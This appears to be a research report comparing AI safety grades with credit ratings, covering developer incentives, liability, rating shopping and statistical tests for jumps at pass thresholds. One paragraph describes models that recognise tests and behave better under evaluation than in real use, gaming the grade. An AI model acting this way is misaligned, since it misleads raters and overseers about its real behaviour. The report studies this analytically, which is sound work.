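Safety spending, like debt, should be measured as a ratio. A developer that spends $100 million of its $2 billion research budget on safety spends 5% of the budget. If the budget doubles and safety spending stays the same, the share falls to 2.5%, although the developer has not removed any safeguards. A study would therefore find a large change if it measured safety spending as a share of the budget, but none if it measured dollars.

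Leverage compares what a company owes with what it owns. For an AI developer, the ratio closest in meaning is the danger of what it deploys relative to its safeguards. Nobody can measure that ratio well, so researchers would have to use several of the measures in the table. These might vary with ratings in different ways, as bond sales and total debt do in credit markets.

Wasserbacher and Spindler estimate that companies with worse credit ratings carry more debt. If AI developers followed the same pattern, those with worse safety ratings would take more risk, for example by releasing models sooner or more widely, which is the opposite of what a safety rating is meant to achieve.

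A developer with an F might decide that a good grade is out of reach, just as Wasserbacher and Spindler suggested that companies far below investment grade have stopped trying to return to it. xAI stopped answering the AI Safety Index survey after two D grades, which fits this explanation, but one company is very little evidence. The same pattern would appear even if grades had no influence, because careless developers would both take more risk and get lower grades. Credit researchers face this problem too, since debt itself lowers a company's rating.

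A company also can't borrow unless somebody agrees to lend, and lenders may refuse a borrower with a very poor rating. But a developer doesn't need the consent of everyone a release might harm, so it can go ahead with a risky release unless a regulator, insurer or supplier steps in.

### Who bears the loss

Suppose an investor holds $100 million of a company's bonds and would recover 40% of that in a default. If a one-notch downgrade raises the yearly chance of default from 0.2% to 0.3%, the investor's expected loss rises by $60,000 a year. The investor therefore has a reason to ask for a slightly higher yield at each notch, regardless of the rules.

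Suppose that a catastrophe caused by an AI developer's model would do $100 billion of damage, and that one corporate customer would bear $10 million of it. The same rise in probability, from 0.2% to 0.3%, adds $10,000 a year to this customer's expected loss and $100 million a year to the total. Even 1,000 such customers would bear only a tenth of the increase. The rest would fall on people who, as Brundage and colleagues put it, have little ability to "scrutinize or contest" what the developers do.

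In its 2026 filing for an initial public offering (IPO), Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, made a related complaint that the filing had little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus to cover them. The gap is unsurprising, because securities disclosure rules exist mainly to protect investors.

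The contrast with credit is only partial. A default also hurts employees and suppliers, who may never have looked at the company's rating. Many AI failures mostly hurt the customer, for example when an agent deletes the customer's records or leaks its data. A customer choosing between agents has good reason to care about small differences in how often this happens. The loss premise is therefore much more plausible for a grade that measures everyday reliability than for one that measures catastrophic risk.

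Liability could make developers care about outsiders' losses too, but only up to the value of what they own. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the money Anthropic had on hand at $131 billion. That is far more than the $1 billion of damage that counts as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act, so the threat of lawsuits could give a company like Anthropic a reason to reduce the risk of smaller catastrophes by degrees. It would give the company much less reason to limit damage to $500 billion rather than $1 trillion, because either could bankrupt it. Anthropic also needs money for $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026).

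Liability can also produce a jump at certification, as with Connecticut's certificates. Langenbucher notes that under EU product liability law, a company can use an outside certifier's documentation to help rebut a presumption that its product was defective.

Holding the rater liable instead is difficult. Langenbucher describes the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that made breast implants from industrial silicone. The company chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, to assess whether it met EU rules. A patient sued TÜV, arguing that unannounced inspections or a check of the company's invoices would have exposed the fraud. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to do either, and left it to national law to decide when harmed patients could claim damages.

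Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

Staff are a more promising answer. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, and some may refuse to work for a developer with a poor grade even though they would bear only a tiny share of any harm. Because people have different limits, their reactions would add up to a gradual response. But employees often own shares in the company, and a fast release may raise the value of those shares. No study has measured which effect is stronger.

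Reputation should work well to deter ordinary failures, because customers can leave a developer whose products keep failing. For catastrophes it has the same limit as liability, since a company can't lose more than all of its customers. A catastrophe would probably also damage the reputation of careful rivals, which weakens each developer's reason to be careful.

### Buyers who copy one another

Bond buyers have many different minimum grades, but large groups of them share one, so this difference from AI is easy to exaggerate. In the Chinese news report *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*, 鲍 explains that a BBB- rating would let an AI developer sell bonds to insurers, banks and other investors with conservative mandates. This investment-grade line is one of the clearest examples of a jump at a threshold.

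AI developers have many customers. Anthropic has reported that more than 1,000 businesses were each spending over $1 million a year with it, according to EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating* (2026). With that many customers, the response to a safety rating could easily be gradual.

As in the model with 100 buyers, that depends on how many customers share a minimum grade, and a few large customers could matter most. Suppose five large customers each provide 10% of a developer's revenue, and hundreds of small ones provide the other 50%. The small customers' minimums are spread evenly over five grades, so reaching each grade adds 10% of revenue from them. If the large customers each choose a different one of these grades, every grade adds 20% in total. If all five copy the government's purchasing standard, the grade it requires adds 60% and the others add 10% each.

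Customers are likely to copy government requirements because few have the expertise to judge a safety grade themselves. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits from their AI suppliers, with stricter requirements in areas such as health and defence. A company that buys AI for a hospital might well adopt the government's requirement instead of inventing its own.

A regulator that controls access to a whole market creates a jump at the pass threshold without any copying. The comparison with credit ratings fails completely here, because a developer that is refused approval can't turn to a more tolerant regulator in the same market, whereas a company rated BB+ can sell its bonds to high-yield funds.

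A threshold in common use can also be hard to remove. After the 2008 financial crisis, US lawmakers removed some references to credit ratings from regulation, and the EU restricted "sole or mechanistic reliance" on them. Langenbucher reports that some bank capital rules and many private contracts still depend on ratings. If AI buyers settled on one safety grade, they might keep using it long after the original rule was removed.

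### Checking grades against outcomes

Credit agencies can count defaults. Wasserbacher and Spindler's sample alone contains about 15,000 yearly observations of rated companies, and investors would eventually notice if BB companies defaulted less often than BBB companies.

Nine AI developers observed for ten years would provide only 90 yearly observations. Suppose each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is

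0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophe were 0.5%, the chance that all nine would go a decade without one would be about 0.64. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help us tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.5%. It would even be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of 3.3%. These figures pool all nine developers, so comparing those rated B with those rated C would leave even less data and would be hopeless.

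Credit records are also less conclusive near the top of the scale, where defaults are rare. With 10,000 yearly observations at each of two grades, and true default rates of 0.2% and 0.3%, we would expect 20 and 30 defaults. That gap could easily arise by chance. So default records can confirm the broad order of the credit scale without proving that every notch reflects a difference in default risk.

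AI raters could use more frequent events instead, such as serious security breaches or cases in which a model helped with a crime. If there were 20 such incidents a year, raters would have 200 after ten years. They could publish forecasts of these incidents for each developer, and outsiders could score the forecasts. That would be better than grades that make no testable prediction, but raters who predict security breaches well may not be good at estimating the risk of a catastrophe with quite different causes.

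Raters would also have to agree on what they are predicting. Credit raters predict default, which is much clearer because a borrower either makes its payments or doesn't. Langenbucher points out that auditors have settled meanings for terms such as "materiality", while AI researchers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. She expects outside checkers of AI to spend much of their time on predictions for which benchmarks will emerge only later, if at all.

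John Moody's letter grades affected bond yields in 1909, before he had a track record, but investors could compare his grades with market prices, which already reflected other people's opinions of the same railroads. No market sets a price for the risk that a particular developer will cause a catastrophe. Users who can't tell how much a one-notch difference matters may ignore the grades, which would produce no response, or rely on a pass mark chosen by someone else, which would produce a jump.

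### Rating a product that keeps changing

Credit agencies' outlooks cover the next one or two years. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. If a developer replaced its main model every 17 weeks and a rater needed six weeks to test each new one, customers would have a grade for the current model for only 11 of every 17 weeks.

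Brundage and colleagues propose that findings should expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. This is sensible, but it could create a new kind of jump. A developer that makes a small change might go from a good grade to none, and a customer that requires a grade would have to stop buying until the rater had reassessed the developer. A grade for the whole company would last longer, because governance and safety culture change more slowly than models.

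A safety grade can also fall because the developer's product becomes more powerful. Suppose a model needs safeguards of strength 50 and the developer has safeguards of strength 60. If its next model needs 70, the developer falls short by 10 without having weakened anything. It can avoid this by improving its safeguards first or postponing the release. A company's credit risk can also change suddenly, for example after a large takeover, but a leading AI developer faces this situation with every major new model. Its grade may therefore move several notches at once, which may leave few developers just above or below the threshold to compare.

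A safety grade also has to combine different kinds of risk, whereas the many facts summarised in a credit rating all bear on whether the borrower will repay. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of information, and social harms such as addiction. A bank worried about theft and a school worried about addiction could reasonably rank the same two developers differently. Both might give the overall grade less weight than a lender gives a credit rating, which would weaken the response at every notch.

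The last difficulty has no close parallel in credit. Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, and they may behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Suppose one model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.2%. A second model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks and recognises no tests, so its measured rate is 1%. The rater would give the first model the better grade even though it misbehaves twice as often in real tasks. A company can make its accounts look healthier than they are, but its lenders will still find out if it misses a payment.

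### Paid ratings, unsolicited grades and rating shopping

The AI Safety Index grades developers with or without their consent, so its graders, unlike credit rating agencies, have no fees to lose by giving an F. But the graders depend largely on what developers choose to disclose.

Unsolicited grades exist in credit too, and Ahmed shows that an agency can have a commercial reason to publish them. In his model, ratings become less valuable if many fairly good companies manage to sell bonds without paying for one. The agency therefore publishes informative ratings of some companies that haven't paid, which makes it harder for the others to borrow without a rating and lets the agency charge its customers more. This explanation doesn't apply to the nonprofit that publishes the AI Safety Index, because it isn't trying to sell ratings to the companies it grades. It may still want publicity or political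 influence, and low grades for famous companies attract attention.

Uniform leniency or harshness affects the shape of the response less than leniency at the pass threshold does. If a rater grades every developer one notch too low, the grades are wrong but the differences between developers remain. Leniency at the threshold puts weaker developers just above it, as with the scores of New York restaurants.

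Rating shopping can have this effect too. Ahmed argues that it is a smaller problem for corporate bonds than for complex securities such as bundles of mortgages. Nearly every new rated corporate bond has ratings from both S&P and Moody's, so the company's main choice is whether to add one from Fitch. Investors would notice if S&P's or Moody's were missing.

A rule can reduce shopping by requiring more than one good rating. The table assumes three raters whose errors are independent.

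| Chance of passing at each rater | One pass required | Two of three required | All three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |

If a weak developer has a 20% chance of passing at each rater, requiring two passes instead of one cuts its chance of getting through from 49% to 10%. A strong developer still gets through 90% of the time. The two-pass rule separates weak developers from strong ones better than a single rater would. The rule works less well if all the raters rely on the same public documents, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

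AI does not yet have a pair of raters whose grades everyone expects to see. Developers can't shop for a grade in the AI Safety Index, but they could quote whichever public grade is most favourable. They have more freedom to shop when they hire their own assessors. Langenbucher warns that a start-up without an established reputation may find it profitable to give overly positive certificates. A large accounting firm, she notes, has a reputation to protect but may also sell consulting services to the company it checks. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people can move between auditors and AI companies.

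Raters also face pressure over their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (Rao, 2026) reports that bankers for the two companies were pressing for quick investment-grade ratings in September 2026. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* predicts "huge pressure" on the agencies to judge these companies by new measures instead of cash flow and leverage, and compares the situation to the years before the 2008 crisis. Safety raters are more exposed to this pressure because they have no established measures to defend and nothing like a default record to show that their measures work.

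### AI developers as borrowers

The bankers' campaign shows that leading AI developers now care about credit ratings for their own sake. A smaller agency, Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), had already given Anthropic a BB+, one notch below investment grade, in June 2026, according to EconoTimes. KBRA didn't have the company's free cash flow or EBITDA, so it estimated them and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. Radar Digital reported that in late November investors still expected a BB rating for Anthropic after its IPO.

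In one of Anthropic's contracts, the interest rate responds gradually to credit ratings, while the collateral requirement changes at a threshold. 董 (2026), in *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级*, describes a $15 billion credit line led by the bank Morgan Stanley. Anthropic would pay 0.75 percentage points above a reference rate with an A rating and 1.25 points above it with a BBB-. That four-notch difference would cost up to $75 million a year, or nearly $19 million per notch on average. But the lenders would release their collateral only if at least two major agencies rated Anthropic investment grade. The lenders could use safety ratings in both ways too.

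Whether investors would want to study a developer's safety depends on how much of the developer's risk they bear. In June, Anthropic obtained chips through a $35 billion financing deal. According to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, about $4.4 billion of this was junior debt that exposed investors directly to Anthropic's credit risk, and it yielded about 8.5%. The chip company Broadcom backed the rest, the senior debt, which paid 5.75%. Investors in the senior debt have much less reason to study Anthropic's safety, because Broadcom's backing protects them from losses.

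Suppose that better safeguards would halve the yearly chance of an incident that ruins Anthropic, from 1% to 0.5%, and that the junior investors would lose everything in such an incident. The safeguards would be worth $22 million a year to those investors. If the incident would also do $100 billion of damage to other people, the safeguards would be worth $500 million a year to those people. Lenders could give the company a financial reason to improve its safety gradually, but that incentive would be less than a twentieth as strong as the public's interest in the improvement.

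Lenders sometimes look beyond the grade. 鲍 reports that investors demanded higher yields on SpaceX bonds than the company's investment-grade ratings implied. We would expect this from people with their own money at risk, and it supports the view that lenders respond gradually.

Shareholders may be less helpful, because they gain from fast growth as well as lose from a disaster. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic warned in its filing that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz thought the company had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also expects the founders to keep control for as long as enough of them stay, which would limit shareholders' influence, whether they pushed for safety or for growth.

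Borrowing could even make developers less careful. A company rated one notch below investment grade has a strong reason to earn more cash quickly, and postponing a release delays that cash. If improving its credit rating conflicted with improving its safety grade, a developer might well put the credit rating first, because it already determines the developer's borrowing costs, while no contract or rule is publicly known to depend on a safety grade.

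Stock and bond markets make safety ratings more like credit ratings in a narrow sense, because investors who could lose money have one more reason to pay attention to a developer's risks. Public accounts will also make the developer's leverage easier to compare with other companies', although its safety spending may remain hard to measure. These markets still don't account for the larger harm to outsiders.

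### Verdict on each premise

| Premise | Verdict | Consequence for the response |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Partly true: there are several possible counterparts to leverage, each with a drawback | Different outcomes may have different shapes, and the worst-rated developers may take the most risk |
| Loss | True for everyday failures, mostly false for catastrophes | A weak response to each notch, so any jump caused by a rule stands out |
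| Users | True for business customers who choose independently, false for a regulator that controls a market | Gradual sales without a shared standard, a jump in access with one |
| Calibration | False for catastrophes, possibly true for smaller incidents | Users may ignore the grades or rely on a pass mark |
| Raters | Partly true: unsolicited graders avoid issuers' fees but lack access, and hired assessors face the familiar conflicts | Shopping and leniency matter most near the threshold |

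The comparison with credit ratings is strongest when many businesses independently use a grade of everyday reliability. The credit evidence is then a fair guide, and a gradual response is the better prediction. The comparison is weakest when a regulator uses a grade of catastrophic risk to decide which developers may sell their systems, and the studies of forced bond sales are more relevant to that case than the study of leverage.

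Calibration would be the hardest of the false premises to fix. Lawmakers can use liability to shift some losses onto developers, and they can require two raters instead of one, but they can't supply a record of catastrophes to check the grades against.

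## How a jump in the response to AI safety ratings could be detected

Wasserbacher and Spindler could look for a jump in leverage at the investment-grade boundary because they had 1,480 yearly observations of companies rated BBB- and 946 of companies rated BB+. The four editions of the AI Safety Index graded six, seven, eight and nine developers, for a total of 30 observations. Wasserbacher and Spindler's method also predicts each company's debt and rating from 1,840 covariates, and 30 observations are far too few to learn which covariates matter.

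Estimates for the rarest credit grades show how quickly precision falls when there are few observations. With 32 company-years at CCC, the standard error was 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the step at the investment-grade boundary. With nine company-years at CCC-, the 95% range for the effect on leverage ran from about −0.6 to 22.7 points.

### How large a jump 30 observations could reveal

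The power of a test is its chance of finding an effect of a given size. Researchers usually want at least 80%, or four times in five. If a developers fall on one side of a threshold and b on the other, the smallest difference between their averages that a test would find that often is roughly

2.8 × √(1/a + 1/b) standard deviations.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

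| Comparison | Observations | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| BBB- and BB+ companies | 1,480 and 946 | 0.12 |
| Index, split evenly | 15 and 15 | 1.02 |
| Index, C or better against the rest | 9 and 21 | 1.12 |
| Index, D- or better against F | 24 and 6 | 1.28 |

A difference of one standard deviation is very large. The average developer that passed would have to do better than about 84% of those that failed.

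Even these figures are optimistic, because the 30 observations come from only nine developers. If the correlation between one developer's results in different editions were 0.8, the 30 observations would contain about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to about 1.7. Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind have crossed the line between C- and C.

Finding a jump is harder still, because we have to estimate how much the step at the threshold exceeds the average of the two neighbouring steps, and that estimate combines the errors from four grades. With n observations at each grade, the smallest detectable excess is 2.8 × √(5/n) standard deviations. With thirty observations spread evenly over four grades, we could therefore detect only an excess of at least 2.3 standard deviations. With nine developers and two editions a year, it would take about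 35 years to collect enough data to detect an excess of 0.5 standard deviations, even if every observation were independent.

### Comparing scores just above and below a cut-off

A regression discontinuity design compares parties with scores just above and just below a cut-off. A developer with 2.01 points is probably about as safe as one with 1.99, so if many more customers buy from the first, its C grade is probably the reason. The design assumes that everything else changes smoothly at the cut-off and that developers can't choose which side they land on. A jump at the pass threshold would appear as a much larger gap there than at other letter boundaries. Similar gaps at several boundaries would support a gradual response.

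The main problem is again the small number of developers. *Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2022) cites a review in which the median sample was about 1,000 and the smallest was 185. It also notes that the usual methods give little or no weight to scores far from the cut-off. In the Index, four scores are less than 0.15 points above the cut-off for a C, but the nearest score below it is 1.76, so there are no scores just below the cut-off to compare them with.

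Larger samples don't guarantee a reliable answer. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) calculated the power of published analyses in political science and found that only 22% had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Tests with low power miss real effects and make positive results less trustworthy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected jumps are real and each test has 20% power. The tests would find 20 real jumps and, at the 5% level, about 45 false ones.

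In *A Partial Linear Estimator for Small Study Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Swartzentruber and Kaizar (2025) developed a method for small samples and applied it to school accountability scores in Indiana. It outperformed some leading methods in several realistic simulations, but no estimator can make up for having too few developers. Grading products, such as AI agents, would help more. With 50 agents just above a threshold and 50 just below, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations.

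### Counting scores on each side

A bunching test checks whether more scores fall just above a cut-off than just below it, as they do in New York's restaurant inspections. The test needs no data on customers, but it assumes that scores would otherwise be spread smoothly across the cut-off.

Across all seven letter cut-offs that the overall scores have come near, 12 scores are within 0.05 points of one, six above and six below. We would expect this even split if nobody were aiming for a letter, although the four scores just above a C might look like bunching on their own. The evidence is weak because at least 10 of the 12 scores would have to be above the line for a result significant at the 5% level. If developers were three times as likely to land just above a cut-off as just below it, the test would detect this only about 39% of the time.

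Lenient graders can also cause bunching, and its absence wouldn't rule out a jump in sales if developers can't predict their scores.

### Share and bond prices around publication

An event study measures how much a price moves in response to news, after subtracting the move expected from the overall market. To test for a jump, researchers could compare two groups of developers whose raw scores rose by the same amount, one that crossed the pass threshold and one that didn't. It would support a jump if only the first group's share or bond prices rose noticeably, and a gradual response if prices rose similarly in both groups.

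The method assumes that the grade surprised investors and that no other important news about the developer arrived at the same time. But the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for the Index on June 3, 2026 and published the grades in July, so investors had at least four weeks to react to most of the underlying facts before the grades came out. All nine grades also came out together, which makes it hard to separate their effects from those of other AI news that day. Publishing different developers' grades on different days, in random order, would make the effects easier to separate.

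Ordinary price movements would hide all but large effects. Suppose a developer's share price typically moves by 3% a day for reasons specific to the company. With ten upgrades that cross the threshold and ten that don't, a test would reliably detect only a difference of about 3.8% or more, which is $19 billion for a developer worth $500 billion. The test would be weaker still for Google DeepMind, because investors can only buy shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which has many other businesses.

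### What experiments on AI labels have found

Survey experiments get around the shortage of developers because researchers can invent as many developers as they like and assign them grades at random. The closest existing studies test labels on consumer products.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with a low, intermediate or high rating for data security and privacy. Trust rose with each level, and participants were willing to pay more for products with higher ratings. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) found the same pattern with 100 participants and a general trustworthiness label. Acceptance and intention to use the product also rose with the rating level, but opinions of the brand did not change.

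These results look gradual, but three levels give only two steps, and a test for a jump needs at least three. Participants also weren't told about any pass mark. The more useful finding may be that they treated unlabelled products much like those with the intermediate label. If buyers of AI systems do the same, a developer that expects a low grade is better off without a grade, and it will be hard to expose the worst developers through a voluntary scheme.

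*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) found that a pass/fail label increased people's intention to use an AI system. The study described a fictional system to each of 846 people, nearly all in the UK. On a seven-point scale, the average intention to use the system was 4.04 with a certificate and 3.40 without. The effect was about the same for high-stakes uses, such as screening job applicants, as for recommending music.

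Seeing a certified system also made people less willing to use a second, uncertified one. They rated their intention to use it at 3.03, compared with 3.32 among people who had seen no certificate. The gap between certified and uncertified systems is therefore about 1 point when the same people rate both, but 0.6 when different people rate each. An experiment that shows offers side by side, as a buyer would see them, may find a larger response to the same grade.

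The size of the effect varied greatly between samples. In de Almeida and colleagues' earlier experiment with 232 people recruited through social media and direct messages, certificates raised the intention to use a system by 2.2 to 2.5 points. Other researchers have found no effect on trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites work suggesting a "trust tipping point", beyond which labels add nothing. Such a tipping point would flatten the response above some grade without producing a jump.

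Changing what people think of an AI system may not change what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. They recruited about 700 people for each version of the label, enough to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Explicit warnings that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not make people noticeably less sure they were right or more willing to repair the conflict. An experiment on safety grades should therefore measure purchases or prices, not just trust.

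### An experiment with and without a pass mark

None of these experiments varied a grade and a pass mark separately. A better one would show professional buyers offers from fictional AI developers with randomly assigned prices, capabilities and safety grades (D+, C-, C, C+ or B-). Each buyer would receive one of three randomly chosen explanations of the scale, which would mention no pass mark, give C as the pass mark, or give C+. None of the explanations should say that the law requires a pass, because buyers would then have to reject a failing developer whatever they thought of its grade.

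The invented figures below show the percentage of buyers who would accept an offer if the pass mark caused a jump.

| Explanation | D+ | C- | C | C+ | B- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pass mark | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Pass mark at C | 15 | 20 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Pass mark at C+ | 15 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 50 |

Here the large step moves when the pass mark moves, which is strong evidence that the pass mark causes it. If all three rows looked like the first, the response would be gradual. If every row showed a large step from D+ to C-, that would mean buyers care about the letter itself. Without the first row, a researcher could mistake that step for the effect of a nearby pass mark.

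In the second row, the step at the pass mark is 15 points larger than the steps next to it. An experiment would need about 870 answers for each combination, or 13,000 in all, to detect an excess of that size four times in five and confirm that it is absent from the first row. About 1,300 buyers could provide these answers by judging ten offers each. Lee and Yang (2026), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a plan for a larger experiment, in which 5,000 US adults would each make ten choices between AI assistants. Finding 1,300 people who buy AI systems for companies would be harder and more expensive.

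Insurers could take part by quoting a premium for each developer, and investors by naming the yield they would demand. There are far fewer insurers than buyers, so each insurer would have to judge more cases.

The survey experiment is weak because nobody spends real money. A buyer who rejects a D+ in the survey may accept it at work if the product is cheap, and some buyers who accept it may work for companies that forbid it. A marketplace for AI agents could run a more realistic test by showing every customer the true grades but telling only a random half where the pass mark is. Neither experiment would show how developers respond to a grade.

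### What raters would have to publish

Researchers can run some of these tests only if raters publish more than letters.

| Data | Use | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | Comparing developers near a cut-off and testing for bunching | Overall scores to two decimal places, but only letters for the six areas on its scorecard |
| Each reviewer's grades, without names | Estimating how easily a grade could have been different | Confidential |
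| Cut-offs fixed before grading | Ruling out that the rater moved the line to suit a developer | Standard US grade points |
| Dated changes of method | Separating a developer's progress from the rater's changes | Names the new indicators and the new panel member |

Raw scores for each area would add 54 data points to the 2026 edition alone. They would not be independent, but they would give a bunching test much more data than the nine overall scores do.

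Disagreement among reviewers would show how much a grade depends on luck. Suppose seven experts grade every area and their grades in each area have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If their errors are independent, the overall score has a standard error of about 0.11. OpenAI's score of 2.28 in 2026 was 0.02 below the cut-off for a C+, so there would be roughly a 43% chance that a very large panel of similar experts would have given it a C+. This luck makes comparisons near a cut-off more convincing, because the developers on either side differ less in safety.

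When raters change their method, they should grade at least one edition with both the old method and the new one. If a developer's score rises by 0.3 points under the new method and by 0.1 under the old, 0.2 points come from the change in method.

Raters should also keep grading developers that fall behind. The Future of Life Institute chooses companies for its Index partly by how capable their models are. It kept DeepSeek in the 2026 edition for "one additional iteration" although the company had no model in the top ten at the time of selection. If a developer loses customers and money because of low grades, it may fall behind and drop out of the Index, and the data would then omit the developers that the grades had affected most.
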